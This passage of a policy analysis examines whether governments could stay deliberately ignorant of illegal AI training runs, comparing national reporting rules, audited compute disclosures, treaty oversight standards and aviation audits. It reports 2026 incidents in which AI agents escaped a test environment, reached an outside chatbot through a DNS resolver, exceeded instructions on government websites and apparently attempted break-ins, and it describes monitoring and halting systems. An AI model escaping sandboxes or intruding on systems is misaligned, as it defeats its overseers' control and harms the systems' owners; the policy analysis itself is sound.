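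Refusing help can be more revealing, because an offer of free inspectors or training removes the excuse of cost. A government that wants to comply but lacks the means has good reason to accept, as many developing countries would have had under the Montreal Protocol. But a government might refuse for innocent reasons, such as fear that foreign experts in a data centre would steal trade secrets or spy for their own governments. A fairer test would be to offer help in several forms, including money to hire local staff, and see whether the government refuses them all.

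Cuts soon after a warning are probably the strongest of these signs, because they mean officials reduced oversight when they had a reason to look. None of the cases above contains a clean example, but the delay in testing diesel cars on the road comes closest. The Commission's research centre had concluded by November 2010 that portable test equipment was sufficiently robust, and the original plan was to use road tests for compliance from 2014. Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary then prevented the majority needed to pass the first set of rules, which postponed the vote. Some governments also took one position in public and another in the committee. That suggests they knew their committee position would look bad, although they might have been hiding a favour to industry rather than a wish to stay ignorant.

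Local governments sometimes keep the national government ignorant. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013–2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitoring equipment and delayed enforcement to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing bypassed them and sent its own inspection teams. Local officials could have similar reasons to protect an AI firm that brings investment and prestige to their region, and the national government might then truthfully say that nobody had told it about an illegal training run.

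How a national government reacts when it discovers that local officials have misled it can help a verifier judge whether it wanted to know the truth. Beijing's decision to send inspectors is evidence that it wanted to know about the pollution. If a government learned that a province was shielding its AI firms and still relied on that province's reports several years later, it would be much harder to believe that the government had been deceived.

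## How much can governments see of AI training today?

Governments know little about large training runs beyond what AI firms tell them, and few can check it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is right or that a developer has disclosed every run.

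The table gives the main reporting rules at the end of 2026, plus a Malaysian rule on chip exports.

| Jurisdiction | Who must report | Threshold | To whom | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Firms that put general-purpose AI models on the European market | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | The Commission's AI Office |
| United States (federal) | No general duty to report training runs | None | Nobody | A federal testing centre, if the firm agrees |
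| California | Developers of the largest models, mainly about safety plans and incidents | 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The public and the state's emergency services office | The attorney general can sue, but there is no inspectorate |
| New York (from January 2027) | Large developers, on similar matters | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | The public and the state's financial regulator | A new office inside that regulator |
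| China | Firms offering the public AI services that could influence opinion | No compute threshold | Cyberspace Administration of China | The same agency |
| Malaysia | Anyone exporting advanced American AI chips | Depends on the chip | Trade ministry | Trade ministry and customs |

Few of these rules would have revealed the illegal run in the earlier example, where a firm used 4,000 H100-equivalents for thirty days. That run used about 10^25 FLOP, roughly the European threshold. The same firm would have to train continuously for more than nine months to reach California's threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require reports on runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, a thousandth of the European threshold.

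### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

These duties fall on firms that put models on the European market. A firm that trained a model in Frankfurt and kept it for its own research would probably have none of these duties. That makes sense in a product safety law, but a compute cap applies to training whether or not anyone sells the model.

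The duties took effect in August 2025, but legislators delayed enforcement for a year to give firms time to adjust. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). The fines can reach 3% of a firm's worldwide turnover. In September, a Commission spokesman said that it could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

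*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. That is six times the size of the AI office in the invented example, and the unit has much better legal powers, but it has to cover every large developer selling in 27 countries. It started quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. By October the Commission still faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

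The Act gives the office access to models and documents but no right to enter a data centre and count chips, so a developer that left a training run out of its paperwork might well avoid detection. The office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which is its best chance of learning about an undisclosed run.

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, but that explains only part of the delay, because the firms' duties had applied for almost a year.

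National governments have been slower still. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up authorities for the Act, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission.

The delay looks like neglect. Missing the deadline gave governments no deniability about training runs, because the AI Office alone supervises the developers of large models, while the national authorities mostly supervise other uses of AI, such as hiring software. Naming a contact also takes almost no effort. If neglect is the explanation, then even nineteen governments missing the same easy deadline is not good evidence that any of them had a plan.

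### The United States

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government. The order also covered companies that rent out large clusters of chips. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required firms to report every quarter on runs above the threshold, including runs planned for the next six months, and on the large clusters they owned. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

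Ansari argues that the order at least proved that such reporting was administratively workable, though nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete. The lack of testing matters more. The order lasted under fifteen months, and no firm had much to gain from lying during that time.

The federal government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), is part of the Commerce Department and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Britain's AI Security Institute works the same way. These centres can learn a lot about the models firms hand over, but they have no power to find out about any that firms withhold.

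California has filled some of the gap. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety information when they release a model and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The larger developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and send the office summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their own models internally. No other American law comes closer to covering unreleased models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the firm applies Californian and European law, covers the models the firm releases but only some of those it uses internally.

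New York's RAISE Act is similar, but gives firms only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those firms. Neither state requires a firm to announce a training run before it starts, so officials could not use these reports to stop one.

### Eighteen days in June

The American government can act quickly once it is given information. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

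*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to a rushed 24 hours. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. It is not publicly known whether the government had anyone else check the finding. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

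Some people would call the June order retaliation, because in March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to limit how the military used its models. Rasser does not rely on that theory. He objects that the United States has no trusted, standard process for assessing a claim about a dangerous model, so the government ended up taking one technology company's word over another's. He wants Congress to create a review agency with its own experts and emergency powers.

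The legal basis was shaky too. The government relied on export control law, but the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

This episode concerned finished models that were already on sale, so it provides little evidence about whether officials would notice a training run. But a government that can take two leading models offline within a day of receiving a tip cannot easily claim that it has no power over its AI firms. It lacked a way to find things out for itself, and by late July it had gone back to letting the firms decide which customers were safe, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026).

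### China and Malaysia

China's 2023 rules require firms to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a very large model for its own use without registering anything.

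Beijing may still know about AI training runs in China. Data centres need planning and energy approvals, state companies run the power grid, and the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Officials who wanted to know about a training run could presumably ask and expect an answer, though outsiders can't tell how often they do. The government may be watching closely and disclosing little, which is a different problem from avoiding knowledge of what developers are doing.

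Malaysia has become a popular place to build data centres. Since July 2025, it has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips, tranship them or send them through the country. Exporters who suspect misuse must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice, even if the item is not on the official control list.

The permit rule applies to chips leaving Malaysia. A firm that imports 4,000 of them, installs them in Johor and trains a model there does not need an export permit, so the ministry learns nothing about the training run from the rule. This gap has an ordinary explanation. Malaysia was responding to a trading partner, the United States, which was worried that restricted chips were reaching China through third countries. No foreign government was pressing Malaysia to count the FLOP used in training.

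In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*). That may be useful, but each government can share only the information it has collected.

### What OpenAI knew in September

The firms know far more than any of these regulators. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was training on a search task in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It found it could still reach a DNS resolver, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent questions through it to an outside chatbot.

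OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives the timings, which also appear in a detailed report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The firm's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added new barriers.

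The public learned of the breach on 25 September from a technical report that OpenAI released, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). There are no reports that a regulator had detected it. It is unclear whether California's law, SB 53, required OpenAI to tell anyone. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although another clause covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

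Federal agencies were in much the same position when incidents involved them directly. During the summer, OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while collecting information from government websites, and Condon reports that the company was concerned enough to warn the agencies. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for staff to report others (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and an internal safety group decides if people disagree.

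Transluce, an independent research group, found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried to break into a Department of Education website. It also found evidence of a possible attempt on a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI has not confirmed either attempt. Researchers could see these traces because the agents were acting on the open internet. OpenAI now cuts its frontier training off from the internet, which is safer but leaves outsiders less evidence of any unreported training run.

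Until recently, OpenAI's own monitoring also did not cover some training runs, and some uses of finished models, in which the model could use tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds.

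A government with the power to demand those records would learn a great deal without building its own monitoring. The records would not show everything an inspector wanted, because OpenAI designed the system to stop models rather than to measure training runs. But inspection costs less than it did a year earlier, because OpenAI has already paid for much of the monitoring.

For now, OpenAI has chosen private organisations to check its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are competent and seem to get good access, but they have that access because the company agreed to it. Their job is to assess models and safeguards, not to tell a government how much compute a training run used.

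### Audited reports of how firms use compute

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) argues that frontier AI companies should regularly report what they use their compute for, and that outside auditors should verify the reports to make the firms' information more reliable. Lifland's aim is to slow AI development, but the same reports would help a government that wanted to know what was happening in its data centres.

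Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out the steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours, who started it and what data it used.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into categories. The most important category is research that makes models more capable.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of a random sample of the other research projects.
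4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In one of their examples, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers, while 7% sits idle.

They suggest that companies first put these figures in the safety plans that California already requires, and later move them into financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for lying. They expect this to make chief executives check the figures more carefully before publishing them.

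That is the opposite of the incentive Arlen found for companies, and whether it holds depends on what the law punishes. If the law punished only statements that executives knew to be false, they would benefit from asking few questions. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk excuses a developer only if the statement was both honest and reasonable, so ignorance is a weaker defence.

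Two problems remain for anyone who wants to police a cap with these reports. The first is precision. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error for a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 6,000 of them, enough to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about two days. That error matters much less for Dean and Larsen's own purpose, which is to check whether a company has shifted a large share of its compute away from research.

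The other problem is compute that auditors don't see. Lifland points out that a company can get around almost any restriction by doing the prohibited work on hidden chips, so auditors must verify the company's total compute as well as how it divides that compute. To verify the total, they would need a record of who owns the chips that doesn't rely on company accounts alone.

Published figures would be inconvenient for a government that prefers not to know, even if it kept its AI office small. Foreign governments would read the same report every two weeks, and officials would find it hard to claim they had not read it.

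### How much of the weakness is chosen?

Some of the limits on what governments can see are not deliberate. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chips that reliably count their own operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and then another four years to spread widely enough. No government could have them today, even if it wanted to monitor training.

But other tools already exist. Cloud companies keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used, for how long and how they were connected. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, though only where nobody was trying to fool it. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, but not what it is being used for. These methods would miss firms that use their own buildings or split a run between providers, but they would still give governments more information than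 most have now. A country that hosts large AI firms could afford to use them, so in that limited sense not having them is a choice.

The innocent explanations for that choice are fairly strong. AI changes faster than legislatures can act. Ansari quotes an estimate that the compute used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months. At that rate it would have grown roughly fortyfold between December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and August 2026, when the Commission could first enforce its rules on large models. Some researchers want to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The Commission would then see fewer training runs, but the researchers want to keep the rules focused on the riskiest models.

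Low government pay is another obstacle. An engineer who can tell whether a training log is genuine can earn several times a civil servant's salary at one of the firms that need inspecting. This helps to explain why Brussels has only 36 staff. It is not a reason for having no reporting law, since a reporting duty needs far fewer experts than an inspectorate.

Governments also worry about burdening an industry they want to keep, and this best explains the American record. The Trump administration dropped compulsory federal reporting in its first days. In September 2026, after OpenAI's incidents had become public, the president said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", citing its lead over China. But the industry does not uniformly oppose regulation. The same month, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety requirements and backed a California bill on standards for AI auditors.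 A large firm may welcome rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

There is no public evidence of an official in Washington, Brussels or Kuala Lumpur arguing for weak AI oversight so that the government could later say it did not know, and the AI Office's new powers are evidence against that motive. The American case fits the motive best, because the government cancelled a reporting duty, has the money to monitor AI training and benefits from its firms' success. But the wish to stay ahead of China, which officials state openly, accounts for all of this. The public record on China is too thin to show whether its government has such a motive.

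The incidents of 2026 will make the innocent explanations for weak oversight harder to rely on. Before July, a government could say it had not realised how little it would hear about dangerous events inside AI firms. Several governments have now learned this from company reports. What they do with their budgets and reporting laws over the next year or two will be better evidence of their motives than anything they did before.

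## Would minimum national oversight standards close the gap?

Minimum standards would make ignorance a poor strategy for most countries. They would do less about a government that monitors its firms in secret, or one that other countries can't punish without serious harm to themselves. A minimum national oversight standard is a treaty rule on the laws, staff, powers and checks that each state must have for supervising AI firms. Weak oversight is then a breach in itself, so a foreign government that complains doesn't have to prove what the host knew, why its AI office is so small, or even that any firm exceeded the compute cap.

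Under such a rule, the host government in the earlier example, with its six-person AI office, would be in breach before the firm switched on any chips. Other countries would find most of the evidence of the breach in the host's laws and budget.

The table lists what a standard might contain and how much of it already appears in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Element | Possible minimum | What the draft treaty requires |
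|---|---|---|
| National agency | One named office responsible for large training runs | An agency for restricted research only |
| Legal powers | Advance reports from firms, entry to data centres, access to training records | Laws that allow penalties for restricted research |
| Budget and staff | A minimum that rises with the number of AI chips in the country | None |
| Inspections | A fixed number each year, some without warning | No number for the national agency |
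| Penalties for firms | Fines larger than the profit from a violation | Penalties severe enough to deter restricted research |
| Whistleblower channels | A confidential route to the agency and to an international body | Both, with a ban on retaliation |

The minimum for staff is probably the hardest to write, because any fixed number would be too high for a country with one small data centre and too low for the United States. The EU's diesel reform avoids this by setting each country's number of vehicle tests in proportion to its new registrations, and a treaty could set the number of inspectors in proportion to chips. If it required one inspector for every 2,000 H100-equivalents, the host in the example would need two for the firm's 4,000 chips, and a country with a million would need 500. The host's six officials would then be more than enough if they had the right to enter the building,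 so legal powers may matter more than staff numbers in a small country.

Governments already write rules this specific for other dangerous or sensitive industries. Scher and colleagues note that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are on site.

### The agency in the draft treaty

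Article IX of the draft requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency, but the agency's job is to police research. A separate article restricts research that would make AI systems much more capable without extra compute, and research that would help developers avoid monitoring. The agency must stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them what the treaty restricts, penalise violations, and run a secure system for reporting restricted discoveries made by accident.

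A government could satisfy much of this with little effort. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A country with a few hundred of these people could appoint two officials, give them a mailing list, and claim to "maintain awareness of and relationships with" its researchers.

For chips, the draft relies on international inspectors to continuously monitor the clusters that each country declares. That is a strong safeguard for declared chips, but the firm in the example had not declared its 4,000. To find them, inspectors would depend heavily on the host country's own laws, records and police.

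The rules on whistleblowers are much better. Each party must protect people who report violations, and confidentiality agreements can't stop them from reporting. National reporting channels must connect to an international one, and the parties must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The engineer who exposed the illegal run could therefore bypass the six-person office. These rules would work even if the national agency were useless, as long as someone inside the firm was willing to speak.

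### Certifying countries instead of firms

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more complete system. A new International AI Organization would set standards for national regulators and certify the countries that met them. To qualify, a country would have to adopt the standards in law and show that it could reliably enforce them.

They sketch a standard with three kinds of licence:

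- Developers would need one for each model above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, and would tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware.
- Firms that train with large amounts of compute would need one, which would depend on their security and their record of compliance.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one. Their operators would account for every chip they bought, report customers who trained frontier models and refuse to serve unlicensed firms.

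The run in the example would probably have required all three. Its host had none of these rules, so it could not have obtained a certificate.

Certification matters because trade would depend on it. Members would refuse to import products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified country, and they could refuse to export AI chips to that country. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so every member would have to write them into its own law. Punishment would happen by default, and a government would have to spend political effort to prevent it. This helps counter deniability because governments usually hesitate to punish a powerful country on ambiguous evidence.

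The penalty would fall on a whole country, including firms that had obeyed every rule. That is unfair to those firms, but it could also change domestic politics. AI firms often lobby against inspectors, but under this system some would lose foreign customers if the inspectorate were too weak.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge the trade-offs. Making enforcement a condition of certification would take more political will at the start, and if one large market left, others might follow until the arrangement weakened or collapsed. A small club of friendly countries could start sooner and share information more freely, but outsiders would have less reason to respect its rules. A private body could act faster than a United Nations agency but would have somewhat less legitimacy.

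The proposal leaves the supervision of firms to national regulators, mainly out of concern that international inspectors would learn technical secrets and spread them, deliberately or not. The regulators would act as a "firewall" between the firms and the international body. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but the international body would then learn about training runs mainly from national agencies, which a government seeking deniability would keep weak. The design therefore depends on how well the certifiers can tell a working agency from an idle one.

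The import restrictions would also be hard to apply. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A customs officer can't tell which model helped design a drug or write code. A government that wanted an illegal model for its own use might export nothing made with it, although decertification would still hurt the country's other firms. Restrictions on chips are more promising, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones.

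The proposal covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as defence. A government could try to protect a firm's run by claiming that exemption, but it would then have to admit that the run was its own and so give up deniability.

Governments have not created the organisation. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start a six-month process for agreeing on its structure, but the governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 did not start one. Trager and colleagues also thought national systems of licensing and liability would probably emerge in the following years. The EU now has a regulator with some of the necessary powers, while the United States abandoned its federal reporting duty in 2025. An organisation that started work today would find few national agencies worth certifying.

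### How aviation regulators judge each other

Civil aviation has worked this way for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited the safety regulators of 187 of its 193 member states. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* divides a country's oversight into eight elements:

1. aviation law
2. detailed regulations
3. a functioning authority
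4. qualified technical staff
5. technical guidance and tools
6. licensing
7. surveillance
8. the resolution of safety problems

Auditors use a list of 790 standard questions, and a country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily.

Several of these requirements would carry over to AI with little change. Aviation law must give inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records. The authority must have enough qualified staff and money. ICAO recommends that each country use a method for calculating how many inspectors it needs, given the size and complexity of its aviation industry, but doesn't set a number itself.

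ICAO judges a state's regulator separately from its airlines. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, an online tool that publishes scores by country, a grave finding, called a "significant safety concern", means that the state's oversight is insufficient, not necessarily that an airline or aircraft is unsafe. ICAO can reach that conclusion without waiting for a crash.

The United States and the EU impose most of the penalties. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing other countries' regulators. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country falls into Category 2 if it lacks the necessary laws, technical expertise, trained staff, guidance for inspectors or adequate surveillance. One of these failings can be enough, and the criteria do not cover why the regulator is weak.

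Category 2 is a fairly mild penalty. Airlines that already fly to the United States can continue at their current level, under closer American surveillance, but they can't expand. Airlines that don't fly there can't start, unless they hire aircraft and crew from an approved carrier. The FAA downgraded Malaysia to Category 2 in 2019, and made clear it was judging the regulator, not any individual airline. A similar rule for AI might let firms from an uncertified country keep selling their existing models abroad but not release new ones there. Other governments might find that easier to impose than a complete ban.

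The EU goes further by banning 154 airlines, and The Local's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (2026) reports that 126 of them, from 16 countries, are banned because of failings by their national authorities.

Such penalties seem to encourage some countries to improve. The European Commission's *EU Air Safety List* describes the list as a preventive tool, because countries under scrutiny tend to strengthen their oversight to keep their airlines off it. The Commission runs the list, so it is not neutral. But in June 2026 it removed every Kyrgyz airline, citing the country's progress over 20 years (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). Kyrgyzstan also had a lot of help from ICAO and four countries, whose experts trained its officials on site after a 2016 audit.

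ICAO's own figures are less impressive. Among countries with more than one audit in the past decade, 50 raised their scores, by an average of about 21 points, but 39 (44%) had lower scores, by an average of about 15 points. ICAO sees a tendency to improve, which is true on average. The number of fatal accidents has fallen substantially since the audits began in 1999, though ICAO rightly attributes part of the decline to better technology.

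Aviation is also an easier case than AI. An airline can't fly to another country unnoticed, and its home government gains nothing from unsafe aircraft. Most weak aviation regulators probably lack money or skill, so audits, staff training and mild penalties suit them well. A government that hopes to benefit from an illegal AI training run has a reason to resist all three.

### Agencies that exist mainly on paper

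A government that wants to stay ignorant could pass a good law and open an agency, then make sure the agency does very little, much like the company in Arlen and Kraakman's example that only pretends to monitor.

Aviation audits show how far practice can fall behind the law. The table gives ICAO's average scores, in per cent, for four of the eight elements.

| Element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Europe and North Atlantic, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
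|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | 76.8 | 48.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | 70.5 | 35.7 |

West and Central African countries score almost as well as European ones on the quality of their laws, but only about half as well on resolving the problems that inspectors find. An audit of the statutes alone would barely show this difference. The gap has been slow to close, since the world average for resolving problems rose by only two points in ten years. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* lists the same weak points for 2025, when the average for all elements was 69%.

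These scores are more likely to result from poverty than from deliberate strategy. But the auditors didn't need to decide which it was, and a treaty body that audited AI agencies wouldn't need to either.

Some treaties require members to do little more than pass a law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to write its prohibitions into national law and name a national authority, but it doesn't specify how many people the authority must employ or how many chemical plants it must visit. It leaves most treaty inspections to an international body. A compute treaty that copied these provisions would have the same weakness as Article IX.

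The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, has a better method. It rates countries separately on compliance with its 40 recommendations, which largely concern laws and institutions, and on 11 results the system should produce. A country with excellent laws can therefore still get poor marks for results, and the FATF publicly lists countries whose measures it considers weak. Trager and colleagues want their AI organisation to assess results in a similar way. They report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But they also warn that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so better compliance does not prove that laundering has fallen.

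Results are hard to measure for AI too. An agency that finds no illegal runs may not be looking, or there may be none to find. Auditors could test the agency directly by choosing five data centres at random, asking it what each one had run in the past month, and comparing its answers with the operators' records. An idle agency would struggle to answer, however good its statute was. ICAO follows a similar principle when a country says it has fixed a problem. It mostly accepts documents alone for laws, regulations and written procedures, and sends experts to check the rest.

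Audits would also have to be more frequent than ICAO's. ICAO carried out almost 100 audits, checks and workshops in the three years to the end of 2024, so most of its members had no full audit in that time. It postponed ten activities at the request of the countries concerned. The firm in the example needed thirty days, whereas a government could pass an audit, let its inspectors move to other jobs and have several years before the auditors returned.

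### How large would the penalty have to be?

In the base case of the earlier payoff model, not looking was worth 3.3 to the government, while monitoring its firms and stopping the run was worth −1. A standard makes the government prefer monitoring if the chance of failing an audit, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the difference of 4.3.

If auditors fail half of the governments that don't look, the penalty has to exceed 8.6, somewhat less than the value of the run. If they fail nine in ten, it has to exceed about 4.8. The sanction for proven knowledge had to reach about 255 to have the same effect. Auditors don't need to detect a violation or prove what the government knew.

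The calculation assumes that governments with proper monitoring always pass. If auditors wrongly fail one in ten of them, deterrence depends on the difference between their failure rate and that of governments that don't look. If the latter rate is 50%, the penalty then has to be about 10.8.

Paper agencies have a much larger effect. If auditors read only the laws and catch one empty agency in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 43, more than the base sanction of 40 for a government that demonstrably knew about a violation. Other countries are unlikely to punish an understaffed office that severely. A treaty with good auditors and a modest penalty would therefore probably do better than one with poor auditors and a large penalty.

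The required penalty also depends on the country. For a government that merely hosts a foreign firm's data centre and gains 2 from an illegal run, the threshold is 0.3. Even if auditors caught one empty agency in ten, a penalty just above 3 would be enough. For a country that gains 20, the threshold is 9.3.

Some governments would respond to a standard by hiding what they know instead of staying ignorant, a side effect that the base numbers don't show. A government with a real inspectorate passes its audits, but it can still let a run continue and conceal what its inspectors found. In the earlier model, a government that kept its secrets well was better off doing this than stopping the run.

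That would still help somewhat, because a government that knows about a run leaves evidence that it knew. Stopping the run becomes the government's better choice once outsiders have more than a 57% chance of proving that knowledge. A standard could raise that chance by requiring the agency to keep inspection records, send copies of firms' reports abroad at once, and let auditors interview its staff. Without such rules, a standard might mostly give a dishonest government better information to hide.

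### What poor countries would need

Any standard strict enough to be useful will burden some countries that don't intend to cheat. Basing the required number of oversight staff on the number of AI chips in a country would reduce this burden, because a country with no large data centres would need little more than a law and a contact point.

Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation monitor firms directly when a government asks it to. The government would save the cost of building its own technical agency, but would still have to penalise firms that broke the rules. ICAO similarly lets countries delegate inspections to a regional body or another state, but they remain responsible for safety and must keep enough staff of their own to deal with the results.

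A government that accepted this service would lose its deniability, because an international body would hold the same information about its firms. A government that failed its audit and still refused the service would find it harder to blame its weak oversight on poverty.

Countries can improve quickly when they want to. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that the country's aviation score rose from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026. But Nigeria already had a working aviation authority, and a country starting an AI agency from nothing would probably take longer. A treaty could allow a few years for this, as long as international inspectors covered the country's data centres in the meantime. Otherwise the delay would encourage developers to move large training runs there.

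### Countries too powerful to fail

The United States and China probably gain most from an illegal run, and nobody could easily decertify either. In aviation, the United States and the EU can punish weak regulators elsewhere because foreign airlines need their markets. But a country that refused American AI products would badly damage its own economy.

Trager and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. The great powers share an interest in safe aviation and in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, but their interests diverge on AI. Trager and colleagues suggest giving the most advanced AI countries a larger say in the organisation, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for advanced nuclear states. That might persuade those countries to join, but it would also give them more influence over their own audits.

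This problem is sharper in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Its Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and must agree by consensus before inspectors can demand access to a suspicious site. As written, either country could block an inspection of itself. Even if neither did, a country would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Foreign suppliers have some leverage in principle. Scher and colleagues point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. But both companies depend heavily on American customers and technology, and it is hard to imagine their governments cutting off the United States because its AI inspectorate was too small.

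The two powers can still punish each other by abandoning the treaty. A standard might make that threat more useful by giving each side an agreed list of things to watch. If Washington cut its inspectorate by half, Beijing could object long before it had evidence of an illegal run. A similar cut in China would be harder to see from outside, so the standard would need to give each side access to the other's agency. But a government that valued the treaty might well tolerate a thinly staffed office on the other side rather than abandon the whole agreement, and breaching the standard would then carry no penalty.

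### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to secure during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors.

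Reporting and independent checks are parts of a minimum standard. But the announcement describes what developers and experts should do, and does not require a government to run an agency, employ inspectors or submit to an audit, so a government with a six-person AI office could endorse all four guardrails. It also mentions no penalty for a country that fails to apply them.

Some of this may change, because Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. His offer resembles the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues proposed, and would make it easier to ask poorer countries to meet a demanding standard.

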